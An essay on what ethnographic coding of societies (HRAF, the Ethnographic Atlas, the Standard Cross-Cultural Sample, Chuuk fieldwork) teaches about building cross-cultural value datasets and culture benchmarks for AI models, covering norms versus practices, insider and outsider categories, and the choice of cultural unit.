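# What ethnographic coding teaches about building cross-cultural value datasets for AI

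## How societies are coded and how AI value datasets are made

Ethnographic coding turns ethnographies into data. An ethnography is a written account of how a people live, usually based on long fieldwork among them. A coder reads it and assigns a passage, a practice or the whole society to one of a fixed set of categories. Once coders have done this for a few hundred societies, a researcher can ask, for instance, whether peoples who fight many wars also have harsher initiation rites. Kinzer and Gillies, in *Cross-Cultural Analysis*, credit the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor with the first statistical attempt at this kind of comparison, in an 1889 paper on marriage and descent.

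More recently, AI researchers have begun to build something similar, called value datasets. A value dataset is a collection of norms, values or moral judgments that developers use to test or train an AI model, often with a country's name attached to each entry. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what people should do, as distinct from what they do. A value is what a person or group considers important or good. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer people in nearly every country, and developers want to know whose expectations those answers fit. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 such tests and report that the people who design them rarely engage with anthropology.

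### One norm, from the field to the table

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographies of 60 societies for seven moral rules: help your kin, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed goods instead of fighting over them, and leave other people's property alone. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that all seven will count as good everywhere. Whether or not the theory is right, the study is a useful example because the researchers published nearly every step between the source texts and the final percentages.

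The first step in coding a society is for someone to live in it. In 1968 the anthropologist John Caughey spent eleven months in Chuuk (then usually spelled Truk), in Micronesia, on an island to which he gave the pseudonym Faanakkar. He worked mainly in two districts, home to 346 people. *Personal Identity and Social Organization* (Caughey, 1980) describes a man who climbed into the boat of some people selling their catch on the dock and began filling a sack with fish. He announced that he would not pay, and that they could fight him if they wanted the fish back. The sellers were angry but afraid. The customers watching felt that they had lost to him too, since they had to pay for fish and he could simply take it.

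Writing up fieldwork already leaves out detail. Curry and colleagues quote one sentence from Caughey's 1977 book about the island's values, in which he writes that "to steal openly from others is admirable" because it shows a person's dominance. His 1980 article, from the same fieldwork, gives more context. The islanders have a name for acts like the one on the dock, which Caughey translates as "arrogant bravery", and they view such acts with ambivalence. They normally consider arrogance a serious fault and expect it to bring hatred, gossip and perhaps an ambush, but they sometimes admire it in someone brave enough to carry it off.

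Curry and colleagues then chose societies and passages from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. (East Carolina University's library catalogue lists Caughey's book in the archive's collection on Truk.) They used an existing sample of 60 societies, which the archive's researchers had drawn at random within six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and at least one professional ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and could work in the local language. Curry and colleagues collected every paragraph on these societies indexed under Ethics or Norms, then searched by subject and keyword for any they had missed. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 publications, dating from 1704 to 2009.

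To code the paragraphs, they needed a codebook, the document that defines each variable, its categories and the rules for choosing among them. Under property, they listed not stealing ("from your group at least"), not damaging things or using them without permission, not trespassing, and respecting people's homes and personal space. Coders were to enter 1 if a paragraph contained evidence that people consider the behaviour good, and −1 if it contained evidence that they consider it bad. Disapproval of the opposite behaviour counted as evidence of approval, so a passage condemning thieves was coded 1 for property. Even a bare mention of "property rights" was enough for a 1.

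Two of the authors then read all 3,460 paragraphs and kept the 1,426 that were relevant to at least one of the seven behaviours. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, judged those 1,426 separately, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion. Before that discussion, they had disagreed least about property.

Other teams hand most of this work to assistants. *Coding culture* (Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual routine with this archive. Researchers pretest the codebook and work out which searches find the right paragraphs. Ideally, two assistants then code every society independently, for a fixed time and place, and the team measures how well they agree. Slingerland and colleagues trust trained assistants with questions that need little inference, such as whether a people put goods in graves. They worry more about questions like whether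 a religion separates spirit from body, particularly in large societies with enormous literatures, because coders without expert knowledge may not realise how much they are missing.

At this point the sentence about open stealing received a −1, the only one in the study. The other 961 judgments were positive, and 218 of them were about property.

The published table gives each society one row, with a dot under each behaviour that the coders found was considered good there. Chuuk has a dot under property because seven other paragraphs on Chuuk describe respecting it as good. Of the other 59 societies, 53 also have a dot there. Using this table, Curry and colleagues found property in significantly more societies than bravery, respect for superiors or fairness. They found no significant difference between world regions in how often the seven behaviours appeared. They had chosen a widely spread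 sample partly to limit what anthropologists call Galton's problem, which is that societies resemble one another through common descent and borrowing and so are not independent cases.

The dot leaves out the man with the sack and the mixed feelings of the people watching him. It also doesn't show how strongly anyone on Chuuk holds the norm, because Curry and colleagues could code only whether it was present. They also noticed that societies with the same dot differed considerably over who could own what, and that in some places people could own other people.

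### The collections behind the method

Much of this infrastructure goes back to the American anthropologist George Peter Murdock, who compiled ethnographies at Yale in the 1930s and 1940s into what became the Human Relations Area Files (HRAF). According to Kinzer and Gillies, it held material on more than 300 cultures under 700 subject headings. The digital version, eHRAF World Cultures, has over one million pages on more than 400 groups, according to an Azusa Pacific University library guide. The collection is mainly text tagged by subject, so a researcher interested in theft can look up that subject, read the paragraphs and decide what to code. This is slow, but it suits questions that nobody had in mind when the ethnographies were written.

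Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, by contrast, is a table of finished codes that lets a researcher compare societies without going back to the books. The current digital edition is part of D-PLACE, an online database that links such codes to data on language and environment. It describes 1,291 societies, with the strongest coverage in Africa and western North America. One variable, *Post-partum sex taboos*, sorts societies by how long a nursing mother is supposed to abstain from sex, in six categories that run from no taboo to more than two years. The largest category, one to six months, has 120 societies. All six together have 372, so most societies in the Atlas have no code for this variable. Researchers have since checked some of the Atlas's codes against modern household surveys.

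A study that uses the whole Atlas will count many near-copies of the same culture. Until the late 1960s, researchers usually chose their own samples of societies, which made their results hard to combine. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, tried to solve both problems. They started from 200 areas, each made up of related or neighbouring cultures, then merged or dropped some and split two. From each remaining area they took one well-described society, for a total of 186, including the Babylonians at the end of Hammurabi's reign and the Romans of the early empire.

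They also tied every society to one date and one place, typically the community where the main ethnographer had worked. They reasoned that two customs can only influence each other if the same people have both at the same time. They complained that HRAF filed material under a society's name regardless of the date or subgroup it came from. Because everyone codes the same 186 cases, a researcher who adds a new variable can compare it with all the earlier ones. Curry and colleagues, for example, cite a variable that records recognition of private property in 70 of the 84 sample societies with data. That shows only whether the institution exists, not whether people think it good to respect other people's property.

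### Three routes to an AI value dataset

AI developers seldom do fieldwork. They have three main ways of getting entries, and many projects mix them.

The cheapest way to build a value dataset is to reuse a survey. The best-known source is the World Values Survey, in which social scientists have given a common questionnaire to samples of adults in many countries since 1981, in rounds several years apart. By 2000 it had reached more than 65 societies, according to a count that Curry and colleagues cite. The questions cover religion, family, politics, trust and much else. Respondents also rate how justifiable they find various acts, such as stealing property, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A developer can use such an item almost unchanged and treat each country's answers as the record of what people there think. Other surveys can also be adapted. LLM-GLOBE, for example, adapts the value framework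 of GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership, to score models' open-ended answers.

The second route is to ask annotators, whom a developer pays or recruits to write or label items. An annotator in Jakarta might write a question about how guests should behave at a wedding, and others from the same country might confirm or reject the answer. CulturalBench works roughly like this. People wrote its questions about many regions, and separate annotators checked them.

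The third route is to have a language model write the dataset. Developers can have it extract statements about customs from web pages or reference works, or ask it what people in a given country expect of one another. For NormAd, researchers used a model to turn notes on etiquette in 75 countries into short everyday stories. Other models then have to judge whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable.

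AlKhamissi and colleagues sort the 20 tests they examined by the idea of culture behind each. They find that most of the prominent tests measure culture either as facts to recall (foods, holidays, customs) or as preferences that a survey can capture. They think the second approach is popular largely because a survey gives comparable numbers for many populations and many models at once, though it loses some nuance.

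To test a model, a developer gives it the items, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a person from a particular country would, and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The developer often reports a cultural alignment score, which measures how closely the model's answers match those recorded for a group. Suppose 80% of a country's respondents say that stealing is never justifiable, and the model picks "never" 98% of the time. The gap lowers the score, even though many people would find the model's answer decent.

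The same entries can also serve as training material. A developer can fine-tune a model, or train it further, on pairs of a question and the answer recorded for a group. Developers can also have annotators from the group rate the model's replies, then adjust the model to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. A bad entry does more damage in training than in a test, because it changes what the model tells people instead of only giving the model a wrong grade.

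### Reliability and validity

The concepts of reliability and validity from measurement theory apply to all of these data. Reliability is the degree to which repeated coding or measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the data support a particular claim or use.

The sentence about open stealing on Chuuk shows how a reliable code can lead to a false claim. If ten coders followed the codebook and all coded the sentence −1, reliability would be perfect. But if someone building a dataset took that −1 to mean that people on Chuuk think it bad to respect property, they would be wrong, judging by Caughey's account of the people's ambivalence and by the seven paragraphs that point the other way. This is an inference from reading the two works together, and Curry and colleagues did not make that mistake. They treated the sentence as a case where admiration for dominance had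 trumped respect for property, and they left Chuuk's dot in place. They could do so because they had eight paragraphs, whereas a dataset with one entry per group would have had only the −1 or only one of the others.

### How far the comparison goes

Ethnographic coding and AI value datasets are most alike in how they simplify cultures. Roth (2003), reviewing a textbook on the method, observes that anyone who compares many cultures at once has to reduce complex cultures to a few measures. Anyone building a dataset that covers 75 countries has to do the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw a historical parallel, likening tests that ask a model about national foods and holidays to the trait lists of early anthropology. They don't match the two processes step by step, but it seems fairly safe to infer that annotation guidelines serve as a codebook, an annotator's choice of label is a coding decision,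 and the country's name identifies a row in the table.

The comparison fits surveys less closely. A survey organisation samples individuals and gets a distribution of answers. Ethnographers usually don't sample. They learn from the people they live among, and mostly publish statements about the group. The figure "54 of 60 societies" therefore counts judgments about whole peoples, though it may look like a survey result. If a fifth of the islanders had privately rejected the idea of property, Chuuk's row would look the same, whereas a survey with a decent sample would have picked them up.

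The survey also loses context. On Faanakkar, islanders see borrowing as a sign of what they call weak thought, and a borrower has to bow his head and ask forgiveness before making the request. But nobody disapproves of borrowing between members of the same lineage. A questionnaire item on whether borrowing is acceptable would average over the two situations, so the result would not describe either one.

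Annotators are individuals, like survey respondents, but developers often take whoever is available, so the answers may represent only the people who gave them. In that respect annotators resemble an ethnographer's informants, the members of a group who tell a researcher about it. The ethnographer, however, has months to compare what informants say with what their neighbours say and do.

Norms that a model generates from scratch have no real counterpart in ethnography. A reader can trace Chuuk's dot to a paragraph, and then to a named author who was on the island in 1968, but a model's sentence about manners in some country may have no source to check.

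Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields, though this is again an inference. Murdock and White built their sample to look for relationships across societies, and one wrong code among 186 will seldom change a correlation much. In an AI value dataset, a country's entry may be the only data the developer has on a question for that country. If that entry is wrong, no other data offsets the error, and the people it misdescribes may end up using the model.

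## Rules, practices and values: what a coded entry records

A value dataset can mislead even when every entry is correct, because users may misunderstand what an entry records. For example, an entry for a country might read "a married couple lives with the wife's family". This could record a norm (what couples are expected to do), a practice (what most couples do) or a value (what most survey respondents personally approve of). These can differ, because people sometimes break rules they believe in and follow rules they dislike.

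The entry also contains a category that somebody chose. A coder who writes "the wife's family" assumes that the people described define a family as the coder does, and that a couple there decides between two families rather than, for example, between two pieces of land. Every record of a norm, practice or value depends on such a category, which may come from the people described or from the researcher.

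### What people say and what they do

On Losap, a small atoll about 30 miles from Chuuk, a married man is supposed to live with his mother's brother. The anthropologist John Fischer counted 94 couples there and found 53 living that way, 22 with the wife's kin, 16 with the husband's father and 2 on their own. He could not classify the last one. Men did most of the farming, so a family whose surviving members were all women preferred to bring husbands in. A dataset that recorded only the norm would correctly report what people on Losap consider proper, but it would not show that more than two in five couples lived elsewhere.

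Almost everyone can agree on a norm that is still a poor guide to what people do. Howard's (1963) *Land, Activity Systems, and Decision-making Models in Rotuma* describes the feast that parents on the Pacific island of Rotuma give when a child comes home from a long holiday or takes first communion. The father prepares an earth oven for a pig, and the mother cooks everything that doesn't go into it. The child does no work, eats first and gets the pig's head, the prestigious part. Howard thinks virtually all Rotumans would agree that this is how to do it, but he declines to say how well it predicts a real feast. He writes that an investigator would have to watch a number of feasts to find out, and work out which principles fit what people did.

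Ward Goodenough learned from his own mistakes that the rules people state can differ from how they behave. He went to Chuuk in 1947 as a graduate student, on a Yale team led by Murdock, and late in his stay he became a "brother" to an islander of about his own age. *Property, Kin, and Community on Truk* (Goodenough 1951) reports that he behaved as his informants had told him to, but people often reacted quite differently from how the informants had said they would, and he made a fool of himself more than once. He concluded that many of the rules were inaccurate generalisations or "approximate rules of thumb", and that many of his own questions had been beside the point.

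People's stated reasons need checking too. Appell (1973) reports in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism* that the Rungus of Borneo usually say they move house to get better farmland. Quite often they are really trying to escape spirits that have made the family ill, but they don't say so because mentioning the spirits might draw them to the new house. An annotator who asked the Rungus why people move would get fluent, consistent answers that were often false.

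Norms and values are harder to separate in fieldwork because ethnographers hear about both from the same people. In the codebook that Curry and colleagues used, the question is whether people "consider" a behaviour good, which could mean that the group expects it or that each member happens to approve of it. The difference hardly matters for their question, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to know how many people in the group would object if a chatbot advised against the behaviour. Goodenough himself came to doubt that shared usage implies shared opinion, arguing in a 1967 work on kinship terms that people who use the same words in the same way may only have the illusion of a common view.

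### Insider and outsider categories

Anthropologists call a category emic if the people they study make the distinction themselves, and etic if an outside analyst applies it to compare one people with another. Appell traces the pair to the linguist Kenneth Pike, who in 1954 formed the terms from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic". English speakers pronounce the p in "pin" with a puff of air and the p in "spin" without one. A phonetician writes the two sounds differently because the phonetic alphabet has to serve every language. English speakers treat them as one sound, but Hindi speakers treat them as two because the puff of air can turn one word into another.

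Whether a description is emic or etic is independent of whether it records norms or behaviour. A researcher can use people's own categories to count what they do (how many men moved to their wife's lineage land this year), or use outside categories to ask about norms (whether people approve of "matrilocal residence").

### Two censuses on one island

The best-known case of categories changing a result comes from Romonum, a small island of about 240 people in Chuuk's lagoon. Murdock began a census there in 1947, recording each person's name, age, sex, marital status and lineage. He and Goodenough added genealogies and a map showing who owned each named plot, and Goodenough finished the work after Murdock left. A few years later, Fischer took his own census of the same community.

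Both men sorted married couples with the standard terms of comparative anthropology. A couple is matrilocal if it lives with the wife's kin, patrilocal if it lives with the husband's father, and avunculocal if it lives with the husband's mother's brother. Goodenough counted nearly three quarters of the couples as matrilocal and very few as patrilocal. Fischer counted little more than half as matrilocal and almost a third as patrilocal. Goodenough pointed out in 1956 that a comparativist would call the island matrilocal based on his figures, but might well call it bilocal (couples live with either side) based on Fischer's. In a table like the *Ethnographic Atlas*, that difference would change the islanders' category.

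Both men may have counted correctly. On Chuuk, people belong to their mother's lineage, and families build their houses on lineage land. Imagine a young man who brings his wife to live where he grew up, in a house with both his parents. The couple lives with the husband's father, so by the usual definition it is patrilocal. But the father is there only because he once moved to his own wife's land, which belongs to the lineage she shares with her son. The islanders see the young couple as having settled with the husband's lineage, and the father's presence as incidental. An anthropologist who thinks in lineages will therefore call the couple avunculocal, after the husband's maternal uncles, who are the senior men of that lineage.

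Goodenough concluded, in a passage Appell quotes, that it is a fallacy to classify people's choices by criteria that "exist only in the heads of the anthropologists". The islanders choose where to live by their own criteria, and an ethnographer's job is to find them. A comparativist looks for principles common to many societies and needs different concepts, so Goodenough wanted to keep the two kinds of work separate.

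He had already given a practical reason in the 1951 book. Knowing that residence on Chuuk is usually matrilocal, he wrote, will not help a reader who marries a woman there to decide where to live. The reader would need to know the conditions under which couples join the wife's kin, which even an accurate percentage does not record. By his account, her lineage needs land to build on, enough women to make up a household, and one woman with the experience to run it. The husband's own lineage must not live too far away, and his sisters must not need his labour.

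Fischer replied in 1958 that censuses needed better rules. According to a student abstract in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1958*, he proposed four. Two were to classify everybody in the community, including the unmarried, and to go by who was living in the household when a person joined it, not who happened to be there on census day. He admitted that adoption made classification difficult. He also found it hard to say how long a visit must last before it counts as a move, and recommended using the inhabitants' own definition of residence to decide. He wanted separate vocabularies for where an individual lives at a given moment and for the general pattern of a society.

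Fischer concedes a good deal to Goodenough here. He kept the outsider's typology but let the islanders decide what counts as living somewhere, and he used separate vocabularies for describing individuals and labelling a society, recognising that these serve different purposes. But he did not accept that the problem called for a new kind of ethnography.

Appell admired the new ethnography but thought Goodenough had overdrawn the contrast. Nobody can describe a society entirely from within, because an ethnographer with no prior categories would have to have no culture. Even the phoneme, on which Goodenough modelled his method, is a linguist's concept that ordinary speakers have never heard of. By 1964 Goodenough had moved closer to this view and thought researchers could build general categories out of the distinctions they found in particular societies. His own analysis of kinship terms on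 Chuuk had turned up criteria missing from Murdock's list. Most developers of AI datasets start with the common categories, but if Goodenough was right, this work suggests that they could collect local distinctions first and write the categories afterwards.

### A rule of thumb beside a survey question

Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, shows how much a single entry in an AI dataset can mix together. The dataset is old for the field, but later work has drawn on it. Crowdworkers read short descriptions of everyday situations, many from the discussion site Reddit, and wrote down the social rules they thought were involved. They produced about 292,000 "rules of thumb", including that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Goodenough had used the same phrase for the informants' rules that he found unreliable.

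The blender rule has the grammar of a norm, since it states what is rude and leaves out who thinks so. Its source, however, is one worker's judgment, which is closer to a personal value. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with a rule, and that is a guess about the norm. They labelled rules with categories from moral psychology, such as fairness and loyalty, which are the researchers' own. Nothing in the entry records whether people run blenders at dawn. (This breakdown is an inference from how the dataset was made, and its creators did not describe it in these terms.)

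Stealing allows a closer comparison because the World Values Survey has a ten-point item on it. Survey respondents answer for themselves, so the survey measures a value, and the distribution of answers shows dissent. A rule of thumb about stealing, roughly "it is wrong to steal", is a single sentence that doesn't record how many people agree with it. But the crowdworker who writes the rule has more freedom in choosing categories. She can pick "rude", "wrong" or "tacky" as she would in conversation, whereas the respondent has to use the researcher's notion of what is justifiable.

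Neither item records whether anyone steals or defines stealing, so readers must rely on their own understanding of the word. A man on the island that Caughey studied might hear the survey question and think of furtive theft or of the man with the sack. His answer could be 1 in one case and 4 in the other, and the published table would not show which he had in mind. A developer who pools rules of thumb with survey answers under the heading "values" is therefore combining different things, even where the wording looks nearly identical.

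### How existing benchmarks define culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues found four ideas of culture in the benchmarks they examined. The two common ones are culture as knowledge and culture as preference. Some benchmarks treat culture as dynamics, meaning something people do in a particular conversation or story, and others as bias, meaning the stereotypes a model repeats about a group. They place Social Chemistry 101 under preference. A benchmark can belong to more than one type, and they cite BLEnD, which covers everyday life in 16 regions and 13 languages, under both knowledge and dynamics.

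They also describe six problems of method and mark in a table which benchmarks have each one. Counting their marks gives the following.

| Problem | What it means | Benchmarks marked, of 21 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Material from sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia overrepresents Western, urban, male users | 20 |
| Nation-state as culture | A country stands in for a culture | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's labels stand for a whole group | 16 |
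| Moral simplification | Rating scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions come without a social or historical setting | 4 |

The counts are only a rough guide. The table has 21 rows, although its caption gives the number of benchmarks as 20, and one row, CoCo-LM, cites a paper about a technique for training language models. The table doesn't mark NormAd as using countries as cultures, though NormAd's stories are sorted by country. In the text, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise two benchmarks for lacking context, but the table doesn't mark either as having that fault. Ethnographic coders will recognise these difficulties, and a codebook would settle some of them.

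The criticisms are sounder than the tallies. Assumed consensus, for instance, confuses values with norms. If 60% of annotators call an act acceptable and the dataset records only "acceptable", it turns a fact about what individuals think into a rule for everyone. Social Chemistry 101 gathers explanations that show people reasoning in different ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that the models still learn from the most common answer, but elsewhere in the same paper they praise the dataset for keeping graded judgments. Both can be true, since people who train models on a dataset may discard the disagreement it preserves.

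### Whether a norm survives outside its setting

Behind several of these complaints is an older and more radical one. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in 1973 that ethnography should be "thick description", an account of what people's acts mean to them. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is of boys contracting an eyelid. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and another is making fun of the winker. A camera would record the same movement each time. Applied to coding, the argument goes like this:

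1. What an act is depends on what it means to the people involved.
2. That meaning depends on the setting: who is acting, in front of whom, and after what history.
3. A coded entry removes the setting.
4. The entry therefore no longer records the norm, and two societies with the same code may have nothing in common.

The claim that meaning depends on setting is hard to dispute. The islanders watching the man with the sack saw a display of arrogant bravery, and a stranger who saw only a theft would have missed most of what was happening. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept this argument and add a later idea from anthropology, that ethnographers partly create a culture by writing about it. On that view, a benchmark designer can't repair an entry just by going back to the original book, because the book is already one person's interpretation.

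Comparativists usually reject the inference that when context is lost, the norm is lost too. They say that some of the setting goes but often enough remains for the question at hand. The anthropologist Floyd Lounsbury defended this position for kinship terms, where critics held that sorting relatives by genealogy forced a Western idea on everyone else. He replied that if the idea were foreign to the data, it should produce confusion, yet a few simple rules based on genealogy reproduced the terms that ethnographers had recorded. He thought researchers should test how far each area of culture can be compared across societies rather than settle the matter in advance. Appell was impressed but objected that the same system of kin terms turns up in societies that are otherwise very different, so it isn't obvious what the successful rules have captured.

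Lounsbury's suggestion seems right, and it makes the answer depend on the question. A dot in a table is enough for what Curry and colleagues wanted to know about property, but it is nearly useless to someone on Chuuk who wants to know whether he may take a cousin's canoe. People tend to bring chatbots the second kind of question. So the comparativists' defence works fairly well for a developer checking whether a model's answers lean towards some countries over others, but much less well for one who wants the model to give advice. This conclusion rests on the information each use requires, and no study cited here has tested it directly.

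### Testing models on situations

AlKhamissi and colleagues propose putting the setting back into test scenarios. They want designers to write the scenarios with members of the culture and include the tone, history and differences in power that people use to interpret a remark. They also want models to explain their judgments as well as rate the act, and designers to record where members of a group disagree, so that a contested question can have more than one acceptable answer. This is a position paper, and it includes no experiment showing that such tests would rank models differently from existing ones.

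On Chuuk, borrowing calls for an apology only outside the lineage. A test item based on this rule might pair two scenarios, one in which a man asks to borrow a tool from a member of his own lineage and one in which he asks somebody outside it. A model that gives the same advice in both has learned at most a general attitude to borrowing. Pairs like this are easy to score, but each one needs an informant who knows which detail makes the difference, because a list of isolated statements doesn't include that information.

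Adding a story is not enough. NormAd already uses stories, but AlKhamissi and colleagues still flag it for moral simplification. They find that many existing scenarios are generic, with little that ties them to a place.

They also recommend checking what a model says against what it does in a simulation. They cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models expressing very little bias when asked still treated social groups differently in simulated situations. Goodenough had a similar experience on Romonum, where he learned the rules by asking questions but discovered where they failed only by taking part. Unlike an islander's conduct, which is evidence about his own society, a model's conduct is evidence only about the model.

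Even a good scenario needs an answer key, and whoever writes it must again choose between norm and practice. A test item could describe a Rotuman child's homecoming and ask who should get the pig's head. Howard's account gives the answer that nearly every islander would give. If the item asked who will get it, someone would have to observe the feasts to find the answer.

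## Which group of people an entry describes

In 1889, after Tylor presented his comparison of marriage and descent rules to the Anthropological Institute in London, the anatomist William Flower raised a difficulty about what Tylor was comparing. According to Encyclopedia.com's article on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, Flower said that any such method depends on the units of comparison having equivalent value. If one row of a table is a village and the next is a religion spread over several kingdoms, it's hard to say what a count of rows means. (Galton's objection, that the societies weren't independent cases, dates from the same discussion.)

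AI value datasets have the same difficulty. A dataset with one row per country gives India's 1.4 billion people as much space as Malta's half a million. Another problem is that everybody belongs to several groups at once. A Catholic on Romonum is also an islander of Chuuk and a citizen of the Federated States of Micronesia, and each of those groups might answer a question about manners differently. Whoever writes an entry has to choose its cultural unit, the group it describes.

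### The cultunit and the Lue

The American anthropologist Raoul Naroll tried to meet Flower's requirement by defining a unit he called the "cultunit" in *On Ethnic Unit Classification* (1964). He found six criteria that his colleagues had used to tell one people from another: language, political organisation, adjoining territory, the distribution of the traits under study, adaptation to the environment, and the structure of local communities. He kept the first three. A cultunit is a group of neighbouring people who speak mutually intelligible dialects at home and belong to the same state or, where there is no state, to the same network of regular contact. Naroll wanted units comparable enough for statistical work, and a coder could apply this definition to any people without knowing what they called themselves.

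A year later, Moerman's *Ethnic Identification in a Complex Civilization* (1965) described a people the definition didn't fit. Moerman had lived for fourteen months in Ban Ping, a village in northern Thailand whose inhabitants call themselves Lue, and he couldn't give a simple answer when people asked whom he had studied.

Language, politics and customs didn't settle who was Lue. Dialects in the region blend into one another. The villagers said that the Khyn, supposedly another people, "speak as we do", but that the Lue of a district called Chiengkhawng were very hard to understand. The old Lue state had its capital in what is now southern China, while Ban Ping is in Thailand. The Lue around Ban Ping had until recently built longhouses for several families, but so had the Black Thai, and some other Lue had not. Lue women's sarongs, once sold to a neighbouring hill people, were described in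 the literature as that people's traditional skirt.

Judging from Moerman's description, Naroll's definition, applied strictly, would probably put Ban Ping in the same unit as its Northern Thai neighbours, since they share a government and can understand each other, and would put the Lue of China in another. Yet the villagers and their neighbours agree that the people of Ban Ping are Lue.

Moerman therefore treated the name as essential. He wrote that a person is Lue by believing and calling himself Lue and by acting in ways that bear it out. Shared language and government are common causes or consequences of being one people, but the name shows where people themselves see a boundary. An ethnographer then has to find out which differences they use to draw that boundary. Moerman guessed that for the villagers, Buddhism separated Thai from hill peoples, sticky rice separated Northern from Central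 Thai, and tattoo style separated the Lue from similar groups nearby.

He acknowledged the drawbacks. People change what they call themselves. When traders from Ban Ping visited the Pasang district in about 1910, people there told them, "You speak as our grandparents did." Fifty years later, nearly everyone in Pasang considered themselves Yuan, another Northern Thai people. Outsiders also use names inconsistently. The Siamese use *Yang* for the Karen, while the Eastern Lao use it for the Lue. And one person can have several names, some broader than others. A villager asked what kind of Thai he is might answer Northern, Lue, Phong (his district of origin) or Ping (his village), depending on what he thinks the questioner wants to distinguish. An annotator for an AI dataset could answer at just as many levels, but a sign-up form that asks only for nationality records just one.

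Moerman seems right about Ban Ping, but his solution doesn't meet Flower's requirement. Some names cover a village and others cover millions of people, so a table that used them would mix units of very different kinds. Moerman conceded that criteria like Naroll's might be more convenient for a worldwide sample.

Gatewood (2001), in *Reflections on the Nature of Cultural Distributions*, doubts that any definition can work, and concludes that counting cultures makes "about as much sense as galvanized asparagus". He imagines someone trying to count the world's cultures by listing every candidate, scoring each pair for similarity from 0 to 1, and merging the pairs that score above some threshold. The count would depend on whether the threshold was 0.99, 0.90 or 0.75, and the data would provide no basis for choosing among them.

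This is a good argument against natural boundaries between groups, but researchers can still use artificial ones. Census districts are also arbitrary, but they are useful to anyone who knows their boundaries.

### Four databases and their units

People who build databases have mostly stopped looking for the one correct unit and choose one that suits their questions. Slingerland and colleagues call this the most difficult decision in designing a database, and point out that any unit larger than an individual loses some variation. Three newer databases use different units from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. *Pulotu* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015) covers religion in 116 cultures that speak Austronesian languages, from Madagascar to Easter Island. Seshat, a databank of world history, follows the successive states in each of 30 regions. The Database of Religious History (DRH), described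 by Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna (2023), consists mainly of questionnaires that scholars fill in about religious groups they have studied.

| Database | Unit | Example | What one entry tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cross-Cultural Sample | One community at one date | An Irish village in 1932 | People elsewhere in the same society |
| Pulotu | A people with similar language, surroundings and beliefs | The Kédang of eastern Indonesia | Minorities among that people |
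| Seshat | A polity within a fixed region | The Western Zhou, in the Middle Yellow River Valley | Rival religions and classes under one government |
| Database of Religious History | A religious group | The followers of the apostle Paul | What members share with people outside the group |

Choosing a single community keeps the reading manageable and makes clear to the coder exactly whom the entry describes. Murdock and White left out ancient Egypt and Tasmania because they couldn't tie either to one place and date. But they let coders cautiously fill gaps with information from neighbouring communities, so an entry for one village may include some details about another. The village also can't represent the whole country. Denton (2007), in *Unit of Observation in Cross-Cultural Research*, judges that Murdock and White's sample is more valid as a sample of societies than of cultures.

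Labels can also be much broader than the people they describe. Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna repeat the criticism that the *Ethnographic Atlas* entry labelled "Sumatra" describes the Toba Batak, one of many peoples on the island. The Atlas doesn't make clear why its compilers chose them. A developer who recruits ten annotators in Jakarta and labels their answers "Indonesia" does much the same.

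Seshat's builders were interested in warfare, technology and administration, and a state is a sensible unit for those subjects. It is less suitable for religion. Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna object that a large region over two centuries will contain many religious groups, some of them competing, and that an entry for the state will mostly describe the official cult.

Their own database allows groups to overlap. A search for "Paul" returns five entries on roughly the same early followers of Jesus, with different names, maps and dates, because scholars disagree about where the movement began and ended and whether to call it Christianity. Contributors can also mark an answer as true only of the elite, religious specialists or ordinary people. This keeps much information that other databases discard, but anyone who wants to run statistics on it must first decide whether to count those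 five entries as five cases or one.

### One code for the Kédang

Pulotu's cultures correspond only loosely to languages. Watts and colleagues define a culture as people who live in similar physical, social and economic surroundings, speak mutually intelligible languages, and have "relatively homogenous supernatural beliefs and practices". They treat the people of Choiseul, in the Solomon Islands, as one culture, although their database links them to twelve closely related languages. They separate the people of Mota from those of Southern Malekula, although both now live in Vanuatu, because the people of Mota traditionally worshipped the spirits of stones, trees and animals, while those of Southern Malekula worshipped dead ancestors.

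The Kédang, who live on the island of Lembata in eastern Indonesia, disagree about whether the first human came out of a goat, a piece of bamboo or a rock. Watts and colleagues consider this minor variation within one culture. Some Kédang are Muslim and others are Christian. Pulotu records only one dominant world religion per culture, so Watts and colleagues coded the Kédang as Christian, the religion of a clear majority.

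That code follows a published set of rules. When people within a culture differ on a category such as religion, the coder enters the most representative one. If none clearly is, the coder marks the data as missing. For variables with ordered levels, the coder enters the highest level found anywhere in the culture. In Kiribati, for example, many communities recognised no authority above their own meeting house, but chiefs in the northern islands ruled over several communities. Kiribati as a whole therefore counts as having one level of authority above the community.

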